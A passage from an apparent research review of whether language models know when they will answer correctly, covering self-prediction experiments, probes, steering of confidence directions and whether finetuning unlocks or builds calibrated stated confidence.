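To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter base models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. Model B had trained on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers finetuned each model to predict its own P(IK) on trivia.

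The models mostly got the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the 650 test questions only A got right and the 826 only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was therefore about six percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had the higher average on the same set.

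This crossover could still come from the training labels. A's labels recorded which questions A answered correctly, so A could have learned which topics it was good at without using any internal signal. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model to predict the other's successes. If a model has useful information about itself, it should learn to predict its own successes better than the other model can.

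The result was mixed. On A's record, the two starting models did almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. On B's record, B did better, with an AUROC of 0.8717 compared with 0.8460 for A.

One way to interpret these figures is that B was the better predictor in general and each model also had an advantage on its own record. Call B's general lead $d$ and the advantage of predicting oneself $s$. If the two effects simply add, then

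$$s+d=0.8717-0.8460=0.0257,\qquad s-d=0.8633-0.8631=0.0002,$$

which gives $s\approx d\approx 0.013$. The two effects would cancel on A's record and reinforce each other on B's. An advantage of 0.013 is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it, but this experiment bears directly on the elicitation hypothesis because both models were base models before the P(IK) training.

### Can another model do as well?

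Kapoor and colleagues were more sceptical. Using the training method described earlier, they found that Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were right. Their frozen probe had also done no better than generic sentence embeddings. They inferred that the learned uncertainty is probably not specific to a model, and that one strong model could supply confidence estimates for many others.

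The embeddings performed worse than the LoRA version, so they don't explain its success. The Mistral result may reflect Mistral 7B's knowledge of the world, because it is the stronger model and its estimator saw Llama's answers. Llama 2 may have had information about its own reliability that was less useful than Mistral's better knowledge of the facts.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which score 83.5% and 78.3% on MMLU, each judge both models' answers. When they could see the answers, Qwen was the better judge of both models. When they saw only the questions, Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, with 78.2% and 77.6% of their predictions right. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

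Averaging over both directions removes the effect of one model being stronger, because each model then counts once as a predictor of itself and once as a predictor of the other. The table gives these averages for the pairs whose AUROCs the two papers report, calculated from those values.

| Pair of models | Predictor sees | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
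| Models A and B | Question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.742 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

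In all four comparisons that hid the answer, models were slightly better at predicting their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues used about 3,500 test questions, so each of their AUROCs has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and none of their differences is convincing alone. The comparisons also share models and questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The data are compatible with either a real advantage of about 0.01 or no advantage.

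When the predictors saw the answer, they did worse on their own answers. This makes sense if a model that believes a falsehood gives it as an answer and then judges it correct, while another model may have learned the truth. Tests that show the answer therefore disadvantage self-prediction and can't rule out self-knowledge.

The small advantage also makes little practical difference, because a model's strength matters far more. In a comparison without any training, Xiao and colleagues had five models judge themselves and one another. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, including itself. On average, the AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others.

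Other models' records were useful training data too. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, and it predicted its own errors better than a version trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The version trained on eight models had about eight times as many graded answers, so a model's own record may still be more useful for the same amount of data. But in a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name from the prompts lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what this version had learned applied to language models in general.

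Its calibration transferred less well than its ranking, as with P(IK). After training on MMLU, the general version ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a model trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained model. Adjusting the scale with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

### What the question alone gives away

A small network can predict many of a large model's errors from the wording of the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which questions Llama 3 8B Instruct would get wrong. The encoder has no access to Llama and holds too little factual knowledge to answer most of the questions, but its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

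The researchers identify several cues the classifier could use. Models are better at some domains than others. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers. If the answer key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that says "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn that answers to such questions are often marked wrong.

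On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Seo and colleagues compared the encoder with a probe on Llama's own activations. The encoder's AUROC was 0.826 and the probe's was 0.888, so Llama's activations seemed to add only six points. They then regrouped the questions so that no test domain appeared in training. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Much of the probe's original score had apparently come from recognising domains, but its lead over the encoder doubled to 13 points.

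For a simpler measure, the researchers told Llama to answer in one word and took its confidence from the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. This measure scored 0.731 on the unfamiliar ParaRel domains, slightly better than the probe, although it used only a few numbers from the output. It also did better than the probe on the most strictly controlled versions of two other datasets. Because this confidence comes from the model's own attempt to answer, it relies less on the question's domain. A trained estimator can therefore look better than the model's answer probability on familiar questions only because it has learned which subjects the model tends to get wrong.

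However, the probe's 13-point lead doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. An 8-billion-parameter model contains much more information than the small encoder about which people and places are obscure, and so would another large model. A fairer comparison would replace the small encoder with another model of similar size to the one being probed.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model answers a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Across the full set of questions, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

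Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. They therefore scored the same probes only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with models A and B.

On factual questions, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. It was close to zero in the early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15, which suggests that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory.

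Even so, the probes predicted very little on these questions. In a later comparison that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the gaps on TriviaQA imply that the three smaller models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers. The disagreement test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it has picked up about its own model's success leads it to the wrong prediction on exactly these questions. This disadvantage can only arise if models have private signals, so the gap is still evidence that such signals exist. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much better a model would predict itself in ordinary use.

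On mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage, even when the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can detect, while whether a model recalls a fact depends on the particular model. This may also help explain why P(IK) transferred so well from trivia to arithmetic. It weakens the case for inferring self-knowledge from the original GPT-3 experiment, which used only arithmetic.

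### The Delegate Game

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its own uncertainty in decisions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail.

In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt first shows which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

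Ackerman first gave each model the questions without the option to delegate and recorded whether it answered correctly. For some models, he also recorded the entropy, or spread, of the answer probabilities. He then tested whether these measures predicted delegation after controlling for surface cues: the subject, the type of answer, human ratings of difficulty, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that returned probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

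Many models still delegated more often on questions they had got wrong. The effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation was at most 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation left after the controls, and few models showed the effect on every set. Delegation correlated more strongly with entropy, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best model, which suggests that decisions followed the model's uncertainty more closely than its correctness. Yax and colleagues would expect this of first-person metacognition, since a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no basis for delegating.

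Surface cues often predicted delegation as strongly as the model's own uncertainty did. The models sometimes used these cues badly. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, even though they were more accurate than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

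When Ackerman asked models how confident they were that they would answer a question correctly, their stated confidence depended more on surface cues than their delegation decisions did, and in most cases less on entropy. A model may therefore act on its own uncertainty to some extent while stating a confidence that mainly reflects how hard the question looks.

One objection is that generating an answer might interfere with the choice to delegate, because the possible answers compete with the "delegate" token. When the models first chose only between answering and delegating, the effect was smaller but usually remained. Cues that Ackerman did not measure are harder to rule out. An obscure name could both raise a model's entropy and make it delegate, and his estimate of what educated people know captures only part of this. Adding a second model's entropy as a control would show whether each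 model's delegation depends on its own uncertainty or on uncertainty that most models share.

The models were finished assistants released between early 2024 and August 2025, so the results provide little evidence about base models. Newer models generally did better, and current ones may do better still. Ackerman also found that OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering questions themselves, which suggests that post-training influences how a model uses its uncertainty.

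### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about privileged access, a model's ability to use information about its internal state that an outside observer cannot use. Steyvers and Peters explain that in people, such access distinguishes metacognition from theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

Studies of behaviour other than answering correctly have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model finetuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. The survey also reports a negative result from Song and colleagues, who found that a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical tracked the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better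 than other models' judgments did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its later behaviour than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3, which did not reason before answering. But the explanation and the behaviour come from the same weights, so the same tendencies could shape both without the explanation describing an internal state.

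*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the exchange of training data with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each model learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects as well as the model that gave the answers.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, gave a mildly positive result without finetuning. He told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict its usual answer and avoid it. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to choose again, and none of his alternative explanations could account for the pattern on either set of questions. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Success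 at this game did not correlate with success at the Delegate Game, so predicting one's own answer and judging whether it would be right may be separate skills.

Some apparent successes at introspection disappear with better controls. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should describe its own state better than another model given the same text, and applies this standard to models guessing the temperature at which they had generated a sentence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined experiments in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input embeddings did at least as well. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text,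 the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

If examples in a prompt don't enable a model to report an arbitrary internal quantity, GPT-3's improvement in calibration after 50 examples may also have depended on features of the questions. But a model may have more practice using its uncertainty than using such a quantity.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states. Binder's model might have predicted its behaviour by running the same computation that would produce it. A model could estimate P(IK) similarly, by starting to answer the question and basing its estimate on how strongly one answer dominates. This would not be introspection in that strong sense, but it would be enough for the elicitation hypothesis, which requires only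 that the information was in the model before finetuning.

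## Does finetuning connect an existing signal to the stated confidence, or build a new one?

Finetuning seems to strengthen a weak existing connection between a model's internal uncertainty and its stated confidence. In the most direct test, a pretrained model's stated confidence agreed with its own answer uncertainty better than chance, and finetuning improved the agreement. Experiments that alter activations also show that some models form a confidence signal as they finish an answer and use it later when they rate that answer. But most of this causal evidence comes from post-trained models. Training on one confidence task also doesn't always improve another, so finetuning may have to build part of the connection.

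### Llama 3.1 8B before and after finetuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty over the answer options when it answers the same question in a separate run. In the Delegate Game, which is similar to Ackerman's, the model either answers a question or hands it over. The table compares the hypothesis's predictions with the results.

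| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence tracks answer uncertainty before any training on the task | Agreement was above chance in the pretrained model and improved after instruction tuning and LoRA finetuning |
| Training carries over between reports and decisions | Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence |
| A linear probe can read answer uncertainty more easily, after training, from the activations behind a confidence report | It could, and the directions for reported confidence aligned with those for answer certainty |
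| Changing the activations along these directions changes the report | It did, and accuracy stayed largely the same |

A model that had to learn self-evaluation from scratch would not show this agreement before finetuning. The agreement might still come from the model responding to surface cues of difficulty, such as an obscure name.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) found a similarly weak relationship, before finetuning, between what open models said about their own knowledge and whether their answers were right. After finetuning with a method called ESMA, Qwen2.5 3B separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model tested, with a sensitivity score ($d'$) of 1.02, compared with 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal spread, these scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.68. This improvement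 could come from connecting an existing signal to what the model says or from learning a new one.

The transfer from the Delegate Game is harder to explain unless the two tasks share something. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", so they could not have taught Llama which percentage to write. Training must have changed something that the model also uses when it states its confidence. That could be its own uncertainty or a better sense of which questions look hard. Training Llama on a second model's decisions would help distinguish these two possibilities.

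All these results measure how well the model's reports agree with its own uncertainty, not with correctness, so they test whether the reports are connected to an internal signal but not whether that signal is calibrated. The signal does seem to be calibrated on lettered questions, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the base version's answer probabilities were much better calibrated than its stated percentages. If finetuning taught this model to report its answer probability faithfully, most of the error in its percentages would disappear, even if the model learned nothing new about which answers were right.

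A larger, instruction-tuned model also seems to reuse one signal for several purposes. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found directions in the model's activations that reflected its uncertainty between the answer options of factual questions. The same directions generalized to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and pushing the activations along them changed how the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, so the model can also make delegation decisions in other ways.

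### A signal that forms as the answer ends

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the route in more detail. They showed Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google, trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate each answer using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were reasonably informative, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

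Gemma might compute its confidence only after the request for a rating, or it might compute it as the answer ends and retrieve it later. Activations at the line break after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because they depend only on the text up to that point and the request comes later. A confidence signal there must therefore have formed before the request. However, the prompt opens with a statement that it will show an answer the model gave before, which might itself trigger an assessment.

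The researchers first found a direction that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then shifted the activations along it. Shifting them at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon just before the rating, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Shifting them at the token after the line break had no effect.

They then replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about the answer from Gemma's input. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest phrase. When they restored only the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, the rating partly recovered, most strongly at layer 25.

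Gemma could produce these results by storing a copy of the answer at the line break and working out its confidence from that copy later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break activation from a question with a low confidence rating and inserted it into one with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activation carried information about confidence that could affect the rating of a different question.

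Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism that gives one token access to information from earlier ones. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%, and blocking the line break's access to the answer, at earlier layers, changed about 20%. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But this path showed up clearly only with a very short prompt, and even then nearly four-fifths of the ratings didn't change. With the full prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues accept that other pathways may contribute.

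The ratings also reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. But the ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.75.

Interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on Gemma's confidence ratings. If Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of semantic calibration is right, a calibrated base model needs an estimate of its confidence at that point, before it writes its first token. Gemma's ratings depended instead on a judgment that formed after the answer. A model could therefore have a good early estimate from pretraining and still not use it when stating its confidence.

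The main pattern also appeared with math and exam questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. These results don't show where Gemma's signal came from. Post-training could have created it, for example by rewarding correct answers or teaching the model when to decline a question. To show that pretraining created it, researchers would need to repeat the swaps in the base version of Gemma.

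### From base model to chat model

There is better evidence about the origin of a simpler signal, whether the model recognizes a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations on its pretraining text. The paper counted a person, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

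One direction was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. The same two directions separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they removed it from the model's weights, the model declined far fewer than usual. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat finetuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. The removal is more convincing because it shows that the chat model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction. To strengthen the direction, they added a vector about twice as large as the activations themselves, which might produce behaviour that never occurs naturally.

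Strengthening the "unknown" direction also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, even when the model knew the name. Those parts normally retrieve facts about the name, so the signal seems to affect whether the model recalls any facts about it.

Recognising a name is very different from estimating the probability that an answer is right. Cheang and colleagues showed that models often make errors about people they know well, and this signal wouldn't flag those errors. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked whether the model was sure it knew the name, the two directions only slightly shifted the balance between "yes" and "no", and the unmodified model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. A signal can therefore strongly influence refusals while hardly affecting what a model says about its knowledge.

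*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looked for this kind of disconnection in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked on new questions, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

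The angle may exaggerate the separation, because noise makes related probe directions look unrelated. With directions computed from differences between average activations instead, the cosine reached 0.26 for prompts that asked only for a confidence. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The higher value suggests a weak connection in the base model, similar to the weak agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. But when the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Finetuning on data in that format may therefore have to reverse the relationship rather than just strengthen it.

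Miao and Ungar also took the direction for stated confidence from base models and used it to steer the instruction-tuned versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stated an average confidence of 87.8% without steering, 11.4% with the strongest downward steering, and 95.8% with the strongest upward steering. Post-training evidently kept the base model's way of choosing between high and low percentages.

However, this direction controls the confidence the model states, not how it judges its answers. Miao and Ungar's method finds such directions by comparing activations for the same question under prompts that ask for different levels of confidence, so the contrast contains no information about whether the model is likely to be right. A base model could have learned this kind of direction from how people write about certainty.

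Miao and Ungar then supplied the missing connection between the internal signal and the stated confidence. They used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on a question, and steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Because the probe had learned from the model's graded answers, the experiment shows that the activations contained usable information, but not that the model could have found and reported it without help.

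### Does training one confidence task improve another?

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested whether models use the same internal signal for two confidence tasks. The model either stated its confidence in its answer to a single question or chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. If models use one signal for both, training on either task should improve the other.

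They finetuned GPT-4.1-mini on questions from exams, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on three unfamiliar sets covering common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table shows the average results over these three sets. For the comparison task, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

| Finetuned on | Stated confidence: AUROC | Stated confidence: calibration error | Comparison: AUROC |
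|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Stating confidence | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Each kind of training improved its own task on new subjects, but not the other task. Training on comparisons involves no percentages, so it could hardly have improved the calibration error. It is more surprising that AUROC did not improve, since a better internal ranking of questions should have helped with both tasks. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth conclude that the model learned two separate routines.

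This seems to conflict with the transfer from the Delegate Game to stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B. The reason may be that delegation and stated confidence have more in common, since both concern one question, whereas a comparison requires the model to assess two questions and keep the results separate. The Llama experiment also scored stated confidence against the model's own uncertainty, while in the table it is scored against correctness. That difference can't explain the whole conflict, because training on stated confidence also failed to improve comparisons, which are scored in the table against the model's own consistency.

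A failure to transfer between formats doesn't rule out a shared signal. Finetuning could teach a model to use a signal when it states a percentage, but not when it chooses between two questions. The signal would then have existed before finetuning, but the model would need training for every format in which people want to use it.

Training on both tasks together worked best for GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because it encouraged the model to use the same signal for both. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, training on both tasks improved stated confidence but produced worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone, with an average AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69.

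### Training on the spread of the model's own answers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth created their training labels by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how often the most common one appeared. For the main experiments, they replaced this share with the usual accuracy of answers at that level of agreement. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the label became 60%.

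They also trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on the unconverted shares, so its confidence labels did not use the answer key. On new questions from the training subjects, its AUROC was practically the same as with the converted labels, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher. Labels based only on the model's own consistency therefore taught it to separate right answers from wrong ones just as well, and adding the answer key only corrected the scale of its confidence.

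This fits the idea that models have a good ranking on a poor scale, like forecaster C, but the labels also added new information. Each label summarised several runs of the model, and a single run may not contain that summary. GPT-4.1-mini could have learned from the labels which kinds of question made its answers vary. Some of the improvement may also come from how the model expresses its confidence. Before finetuning, its confidences clustered at a few values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, so many right and wrong answers had the same confidence.

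Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used the spread of answers as a reward instead. They sampled several answers to each question, converted them into embeddings and measured how widely these varied. Platt scaling then turned the variation into a probability of error. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to reason about an answer it had already given and write down how likely the answer was to be wrong. If $u$ is the probability it writes and $u_{\text{cal}}$ is the target, the reward is

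$$R = 1-\max\bigl(0.05,\ |u-u_{\text{cal}}|\bigr).$$

The answer key affects this reward only through the two parameters of Platt scaling. For comparison, the researchers trained another version with a Brier-score reward based on whether each answer was right. They trained both versions on trivia and other factual questions, so the math problems in GSM8K were a different kind of question from those in training.

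| Version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Factual questions: calibration error | Factual questions: AUROC | GSM8K: calibration error | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Rewarded for matching correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Rewarded for matching answer spread | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

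The two rewards produced nearly the same AUROC, so individual grades again added little to the ranking. On GSM8K, about two-thirds of the improvement in AUROC came from letting the model reason before it stated its confidence, without any finetuning, so finetuning cannot have built that part of the ability. The low calibration error on GSM8K is less informative, because a model that always stated the same confidence, close to its accuracy, would also achieve it.

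Training on correctness also brought the model's stated uncertainty closer to the spread of its own answers, although the reward did not use that spread. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and the spread-based targets was 0.52, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model with reasoning. This could be because the model learned to use its own uncertainty to predict errors, or because it learned which questions were hard, since hard questions produce both more errors and more varied answers.

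Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained answers and confidence together in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, whereas Jenane and colleagues kept the answers fixed. They mainly trained for faithfulness, which means that the confidence a model states for each sentence matches how consistently it says the same thing across samples. The reward also included smaller terms for correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

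Their new step was to have the model predict how faithful its own confidences were. Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence was close enough to the measured consistency, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's own estimate of that share. The accuracy of its self-judgment is

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

When a response was more faithful than the average response to the same question, the researchers multiplied its faithfulness advantage by $1+Z$. Training therefore reinforced a faithful response more strongly if the model had also judged its faithfulness well.

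Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA, and testing covered ten datasets, using a faithfulness score with a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.60 before this training, 0.77 after the same reinforcement learning without the multiplier, and 0.84 with it. Qwen3 8B scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83 under the same three conditions. Without the multiplier, Qwen reached 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on one of the other datasets, so what it learned worked mainly on the dataset it was trained on. With the multiplier, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten.

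Qwen, trained on questions from the same dataset, generalised badly under one reward and well under another, so it is risky to infer from poor transfer that a model lacked a general signal. But the self-judgments may not explain all of the improvement. If 80% of a response's sentences were faithful and the model predicted 50%, $Z$ would still be 0.91, and the multiplier would be 1.91 instead of 2. Moderate errors in self-judgment hardly change the reward, so much of the gain could come from giving faithful responses almost twice the weight.

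Training the answers as well as the confidence also makes the experiment weaker evidence about what the original model contained. A model can become more faithful by reporting its consistency more accurately or by changing its answers until their consistency matches what it reports. Llama's average accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.41, so its answers did change.

### Confidence or readiness to commit?

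If finetuning connects an existing signal to a model's stated confidence, it matters what that signal measures. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it measures the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. He had eight post-trained models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate prompt, each model then decided whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

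Across all the models, datasets and prompts, stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Where the probability of the chosen option was available, it predicted both about equally well.

Kumaran points out that the gap alone doesn't prove his claim, because a model that withholds every answer below 50% confidence makes decisions that follow its confidence perfectly, even if that confidence estimates only correctness, and does so imperfectly. He therefore removed from stated confidence the part that a linear formula could predict from the answer probability. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment and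 not to correctness.

However, an imperfect estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. Suppose stated confidence is the sum of good evidence about the answer and an independent error, and the model withholds its answer when the sum is too low. Removing the evidence leaves the error. The error says nothing about correctness, but it does predict the decision, because it helped to determine whether the sum was too low. If both parts follow normal distributions and the model withholds half its answers, then

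$$\text{AUROC of the error for the decision}=\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the error and the stated confidence. An AUROC of 0.64 requires a $\rho$ of only about 0.31, which means that the error makes up about a tenth of the variation in confidence. The data therefore show that ratings and decisions share an influence unrelated to correctness. That influence could be a readiness to commit, or it could be a tendency to misjudge the same answers in the same way each time.

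Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's internal activations. Just after the model answered, and before it was given the prompt about withholding the answer, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The decision probe reached only 0.68 before the answer, so most of the signal appeared once the model had answered, as in the earlier work on Gemma 3.

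We should expect part of the difference between the two probes, because the model controls its decision but not which answer is correct. But a steering test shows that the signal affects behaviour. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with answer probability, and shifted the activations along what was left. Shifting them towards low confidence made Gemma 4 withhold more answers.

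If finetuning only connected such a signal to a percentage, the model could accurately report how likely it was to stand by its answers and still be overconfident about the wrong ones. To rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, training would also have to make the signal depend more on correctness, or make the stated confidence draw on other information, such as the answer probability.

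Commitment and stated confidence may be separate signals in some models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered reasoning models along a "commit" direction and a separate confidence direction, and had them rate their answers from 0 to 9. Steering along the commit direction moved the ratings by less than one point on average, whether they started low or high. Steering along the confidence direction usually lowered them by more than two points. This result doesn't directly contradict Kumaran's, because committing to an answer during reasoning may differ from deciding to show it to a user.

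## How can one tell whether a capability was learned or unlocked?

No single test can distinguish an unlocked capability from a learned one, because finetuning can nearly always teach a model something that produces the same result as unlocking. Several tests together can rule out some explanations, especially if they measure how much finetuning must add for the model to reach a given score. Researchers have had similar disputes about instruction following and mathematical reasoning, and have tried some of the tests on models in which they had deliberately hidden capabilities.

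### Eight tests

| Test | What elicitation predicts | How learning could produce the same result | How calibration fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot performance | A few examples in the prompt do nearly as well as finetuning | The examples teach a simple rule or a success rate | GPT-3 came close with 50 examples, but their labels revealed success rates |
| Number of examples | A small number is enough | A simple rule also takes few examples | 1,000 graded examples helped almost as much as 20,000 |
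| Frozen probe against finetuning | The probe does about as well | The probe learns the task, or recognises hard topics | The probe did worse than LoRA, but read only the last layer |
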